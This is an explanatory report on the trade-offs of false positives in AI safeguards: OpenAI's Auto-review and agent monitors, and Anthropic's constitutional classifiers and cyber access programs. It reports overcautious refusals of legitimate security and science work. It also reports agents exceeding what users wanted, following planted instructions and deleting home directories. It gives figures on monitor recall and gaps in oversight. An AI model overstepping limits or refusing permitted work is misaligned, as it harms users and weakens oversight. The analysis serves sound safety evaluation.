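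Removing all 138 tasks also favors the model whose failures guided the search. A second model might also pass 362 tasks, including 30 of the 56 valid ones that the first model failed. The two would tie at 86.6% if only the faulty tasks were removed, but if all 138 were removed, the second would score 92% (332 of 362) and fall behind. An auditor can reduce this bias by using failures from several developers' models and by checking some questions that the models passed.

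When a model has failed a question, keeping the question if it is faulty lowers the score about as much as removing it if it is valid raises the score. If both errors do equal harm, the break-even probability is 50%, meaning that removal is better when the question is more likely than that to be faulty. In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low may be worse, because the developer could release a model without the safeguards it needs. If a score that is too low does three times as much harm as one that is too high, the break-even probability falls to 25%. For a customer choosing a coding tool, a score that is too high may be worse, which would put the break-even probability above 50%.

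Rechecking a question takes time but doesn't change any scores, so a much weaker flag can justify it. If reviewers still disagree after a recheck, the benchmark's maintainers can publish scores with and without the disputed questions. If the models rank the same either way, the maintainers may not need to settle the dispute.

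## Flags that block or stop an AI system automatically

Many flags on deployed AI systems make the tool refuse a user's request, block an agent's command or halt a session within seconds, before anyone has reviewed the flag. A false flag therefore harms the user or disrupts work already under way. By contrast, a reviewer who suspects a benchmark question is faulty can recheck it before removing it.

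Automatic blocking also makes errors harder to count. A blocked command never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have done damage. Operators learn about false alarms mostly from user complaints, and about missed problems only after something has gone wrong.

### How certain a flag must be

The mildest response is to log the case for someone to read later, which does not inconvenience the user but comes too late to prevent the harm. A tool can also ask the user for permission, refuse one action, halt the session or pause a model's training. If nobody checks the flag before the tool acts, V is zero and the break-even probability is F / (S + F).

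The next table uses invented figures for two problems, one that would waste 10 hours of work and one that would waste 1,000. In this example, each response prevents the whole loss, and the time a user takes to answer a question counts as F.

| Response | Time lost to a false flag | Break-even for a 10-hour loss | Break-even for a 1,000-hour loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 2 minutes | 0.3% | 0.003% |
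| Refuse one action | 5 minutes | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| Halt the session | 2 hours | 17% | 0.2% |
| Pause a training run | 100 hours | 91% | 9% |

A weak suspicion can justify asking the user a question, but not halting the system. Asking interrupts the work only briefly if the user is there to answer, but when an agent runs overnight, an unanswered question stops the work for as long as a halt would.

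Operators can also match the response to how much they know about an action. For its own coding agents, OpenAI allows network access to expected destinations, blocks those it has ruled out, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to deny unauthorized actions, pause ambiguous ones for human approval, and block everything when the reviewer is unavailable. This last rule causes false positives during outages. If the reviewer is down 0.5% of the time, the rule blocks an extra 0.5% of harmless actions.

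Even a low false-positive rate per action can produce frequent false flags over long sessions. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on real traffic for auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. If that rate applies to each action and errors are independent, a harmless session with 100 reviewed actions has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. This is tolerable if a flag blocks only one action, but if it halted the session, a third of such sessions would stop unnecessarily. Keeping the chance of a false halt to 5% over 1,000 actions would require a rate of about 0.005% per action, and confirming that rate would take about 58,000 harmless test actions.

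### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit files in a set location and run local commands but has no network access. It must request approval for anything beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies these requests in place of the user, based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.

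In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and Auto-review examined the other 720. It approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

False denials add little time here because the agent can often recover. If a user needs 15 seconds to approve a request, 720 approvals take three hours. If each of the three stops adds 10 minutes and each of the four detours adds 2, the seven denials add 38 minutes in total, even if all of them were wrong.

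The denials in the snapshot may well all have been wrong. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026. If the users were right every time, its false-positive rate was 0.9%, and 720 harmless requests would produce six or seven denials, about as many as in the snapshot. Trębacz and colleagues also give an approval rate of 99.93%, which also counts actions that never left the sandbox. That implies a false-positive rate of 0.07%, but users face the same number of wrong denials.

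OpenAI measured recall on mostly synthetic dangerous cases, because its everyday traffic contains too few real ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of cases in which the agent had followed instructions planted by an attacker. That figure excludes destructive deletions and data tampering, and falls to 90.2% when they are included. OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny, and that its researchers often agreed.

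In a third test, Auto-review caught 96.1% of harmful trajectories. A trajectory counted as caught if the reviewer rejected any action in it, even a harmless one. Under that rule, a reviewer that wrongly denied 0.9% of requests at random would catch 36% of trajectories with 50 requests each.

### Why users' approvals are weak ground truth

The 99.1% figure treats every user-approved action as harmless. But Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands without fully understanding them, sometimes because they are tired of reviewing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. According to the company blog Hyrax, however, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. The gap suggests that users read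 plans more carefully than permission prompts, though plans may also give them more to object to.

Hyrax summarizes more direct evidence from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among routine prompts. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Paid testers may worry less about damage than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Even so, the drop fits the earlier findings that repeated alarms reduce attention.

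Such approvals can make a perfect reviewer look flawed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and users approve all the harmless ones but block only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They approve about 999 requests, nearly nine of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer would deny those nine and approve the rest, so it would agree with users on 99.1% of the requests they approved, the same as Auto-review. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. A fairer test would compare the reviewer's decisions with independent verdicts from people who aren't in the middle of the task.

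Constant prompts also lead people to remove the safeguard. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch to Full Access mode, where the environment enforces no limits, and that a sizable minority inside OpenAI had approved whole classes of commands in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes users tiring of prompts, and a setting that turns them all off. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on cases where Codex deleted a user's home directory by mistake, most commonly when Full Access mode was on and neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was running.

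A strict reviewer can therefore catch fewer dangerous actions overall than a lenient one. If it catches 95% of them while switched on, but its false alarms lead 20% of users to switch it off, it catches 76% overall. A more lenient reviewer that catches 90% while switched on and loses only 2% of users catches 88% overall.

Users are less tempted to turn off automatic blocking entirely if they can correct individual mistakes. In Codex, a user can approve an action that the reviewer denied. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this approval covers only one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again and may still deny. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the system eventually prompts the user if an agent keeps attempting blocked actions.

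These remedies work less well when one fault causes many false alarms. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, writes that after an update on July 9, 2026, Codex's reviewer mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for data theft, and that OpenAI reversed the update within four days. If this one developer's account is right, even a low average false-positive rate would not have helped people whose work depended on such uploads, since each retry would probably have been denied too.

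### Monitoring and pausing long-running agents

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents with a system that alerts people instead of blocking each action. In March 2026, the company said that a model reads the full record of almost all the agents' work, including their reasoning, and that higher-severity cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Over five months, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of trajectories, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests.

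That is about seven alerts a day, which one person could read in under four hours at 30 minutes each. The false-positive rate at this severity must also be very low. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false and there had been only 10 million trajectories, the rate would be 0.01%.

The workload doesn't show how many alerts were correct, and the deliberate tests make precision look better than it is in ordinary use. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests and were all correct, and that half of the other 400 were correct. Overall precision would be 80%, but an alert about an agent doing normal work would have only a 50% chance of being correct.

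OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged everything its employees reported independently. This doesn't measure recall, because employees can report only what they notice, and conspicuous misconduct is probably easier for the monitor to spot too. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 20 of them conspicuous, and employees report 15 of the conspicuous ones. If the monitor flags all 20 conspicuous incidents and 20 of the other 80, its recall is only 40%, even though it matches every employee report. Even if the 15 reports had been a random sample of all incidents, matching every one would still be consistent with a monitor that misses up to 18% of incidents.

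OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for models that work on their own for hours or days. The monitor follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who then examines the work and can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI calls the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and says it has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It doesn't say how many pauses were false, so outsiders can't tell how conservative the system was or how much the tuning helped.

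The time lost to a false pause depends largely on how quickly the user responds. In the table above, a halted session loses two hours, the average wait if the user checks in every four hours. If an alert brings the user back within 10 minutes, the break-even probability for a 10-hour loss falls from 17% to 1.6%. A faster alert can therefore justify a stricter monitor even if the monitor is no more accurate.

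OpenAI also paused all internal use of the model after several incidents, but people made that decision after seeing what had happened. The same approach suits training runs. A flag can alert someone to look at the evidence before stopping the run, which is far less disruptive than an unnecessary automatic pause. An automatic pause is better only when the danger is so immediate that even a short wait for a person would be too long.

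### Wrongful refusals by Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers stop Claude from answering requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic generates from a set of written rules, or constitution. The classifiers act while Claude is responding, so a false flag leaves the user with no answer or only part of one.

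*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports refusal rates for three versions, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a newer system.

| Version | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved classifiers, same set of weapons | About 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved classifiers, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
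| 2026 system | 0.05% of queries |

Anthropic designed the prototype to resist attack and accepted a refusal rate too high for use in a product. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the benefit of the new design. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop probably comes from other differences, such as the cutoffs or the traffic. The older figure is also a percentage of conversations, while the newer one is a percentage of queries. If a conversation has five queries and refusals are independent, refusing 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.25% of conversations.

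The 0.05% is the share of queries the classifiers flagged during a month in which they scored real traffic without blocking anything. The paper doesn't report how many of those flags were wrong, but because real requests for weapons help are rare, 0.05% is a good upper estimate of the false-positive rate. Even so, if 10 queries in a million were truly dangerous and the classifiers caught them all, precision would be only 2% (10 of 500 flags).

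The new system keeps refusals down partly by sending queries flagged by its first check to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them immediately. The first check uses little compute and flags about 5.5% of traffic. In a million queries, the stronger classifier examines about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500. If the system refused every query flagged by the first check, it would refuse about 110 times as many.

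Sharma and colleagues found that their system refused far more often on advanced chemistry. It refused 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions.

Models can also refuse without a separate classifier. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83% of the toxins and 38% of the benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 6.6% of the benign sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. If only 1% of sequences were toxins, about 2% of Sonnet's refusals and 10% of Opus's would concern a toxin, so treating a refusal as a sign of danger would usually be wrong with either model.

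### When safeguards interrupt legitimate security work

False alarms are especially common in computer security because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a proof of concept for a published vulnerability, to check that a fix works in an authorized environment. With default access, the system may flag the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk.

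Security researchers have described similar blocks by Claude. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports on one whose exploit-development sessions kept ending in the same error. If something earlier in a conversation counted as a violation, the safeguard could reject even a simple follow-up, and researchers had to start over. A false flag late in a long session therefore loses more work than one at the beginning. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026) tried to discuss a worm that targets Claude Code, and Claude Code blocked the conversation. After the release of Claude Opus 4.7, users complained of a surge in false positives, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

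These reports show that safeguards have interrupted legitimate work, but not how often, because people whose requests go through have no reason to write about it.

Some of these blocks are intentional. Anthropic distinguished between prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, and high-risk "dual use" work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which has legitimate defensive applications. Its safeguards blocked both by default. Blocking a defender's test is a correct decision if the flag is meant to detect exploitation, but a false alarm if it is meant to detect intent to harm. A company that uses the first definition can report a very low false-positive rate while blocking many defenders.

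### Appeals and verified access

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the user can do next. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex are rerouted to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. The user can see the switch and report it as a mistake. Anthropic similarly suggests that developers send requests blocked by Claude Sonnet 4.5's weapons filters to an older model and log them to look for patterns in false positives.

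Losing access to an account is much worse. OpenAI says customers who exceed certain thresholds of suspicious activity can temporarily lose access to its most capable cyber models, and they can ask support to restore it before a seven-day period ends. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organization can lose access. At a company with 200 developers, a false flag on one of them could then take away 1,000 working days of access in a week instead of five.

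Appeals help the people who make them, but they are poor evidence of how many other flags were mistakes. Suppose a company blocks 10,000 users, 200 appeal and 180 win. The 90% success rate doesn't mean that 90% of all the blocks were mistakes, because attackers rarely appeal and many legitimate users give up or switch to another product.

Verified access programs try to prevent false alarms by checking who the user is. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI was extending its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a model less likely to refuse legitimate security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers with reduced blocking.

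Verification lowers the base rate of harmful intent, so the same request justifies a different response. Suppose 10% of flagged requests for exploit code come from people who intend harm. If harmful intent is 50 times rarer among verified users, their share falls to about 0.2%. A cutoff that makes sense for the public would block far too many verified defenders. Verification doesn't reduce the harm a successful attacker could do, though, and a stolen or misused account would face weaker safeguards.

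Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is a long wait for someone investigating an attack in progress. Individuals can get only one of the three tiers, and an organization may not qualify if Anthropic can't confirm who it is or if its main business isn't defense. Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks on permitted work. The remaining false alarms will most affect independent researchers and small organizations that do legitimate work but can't easily prove it.
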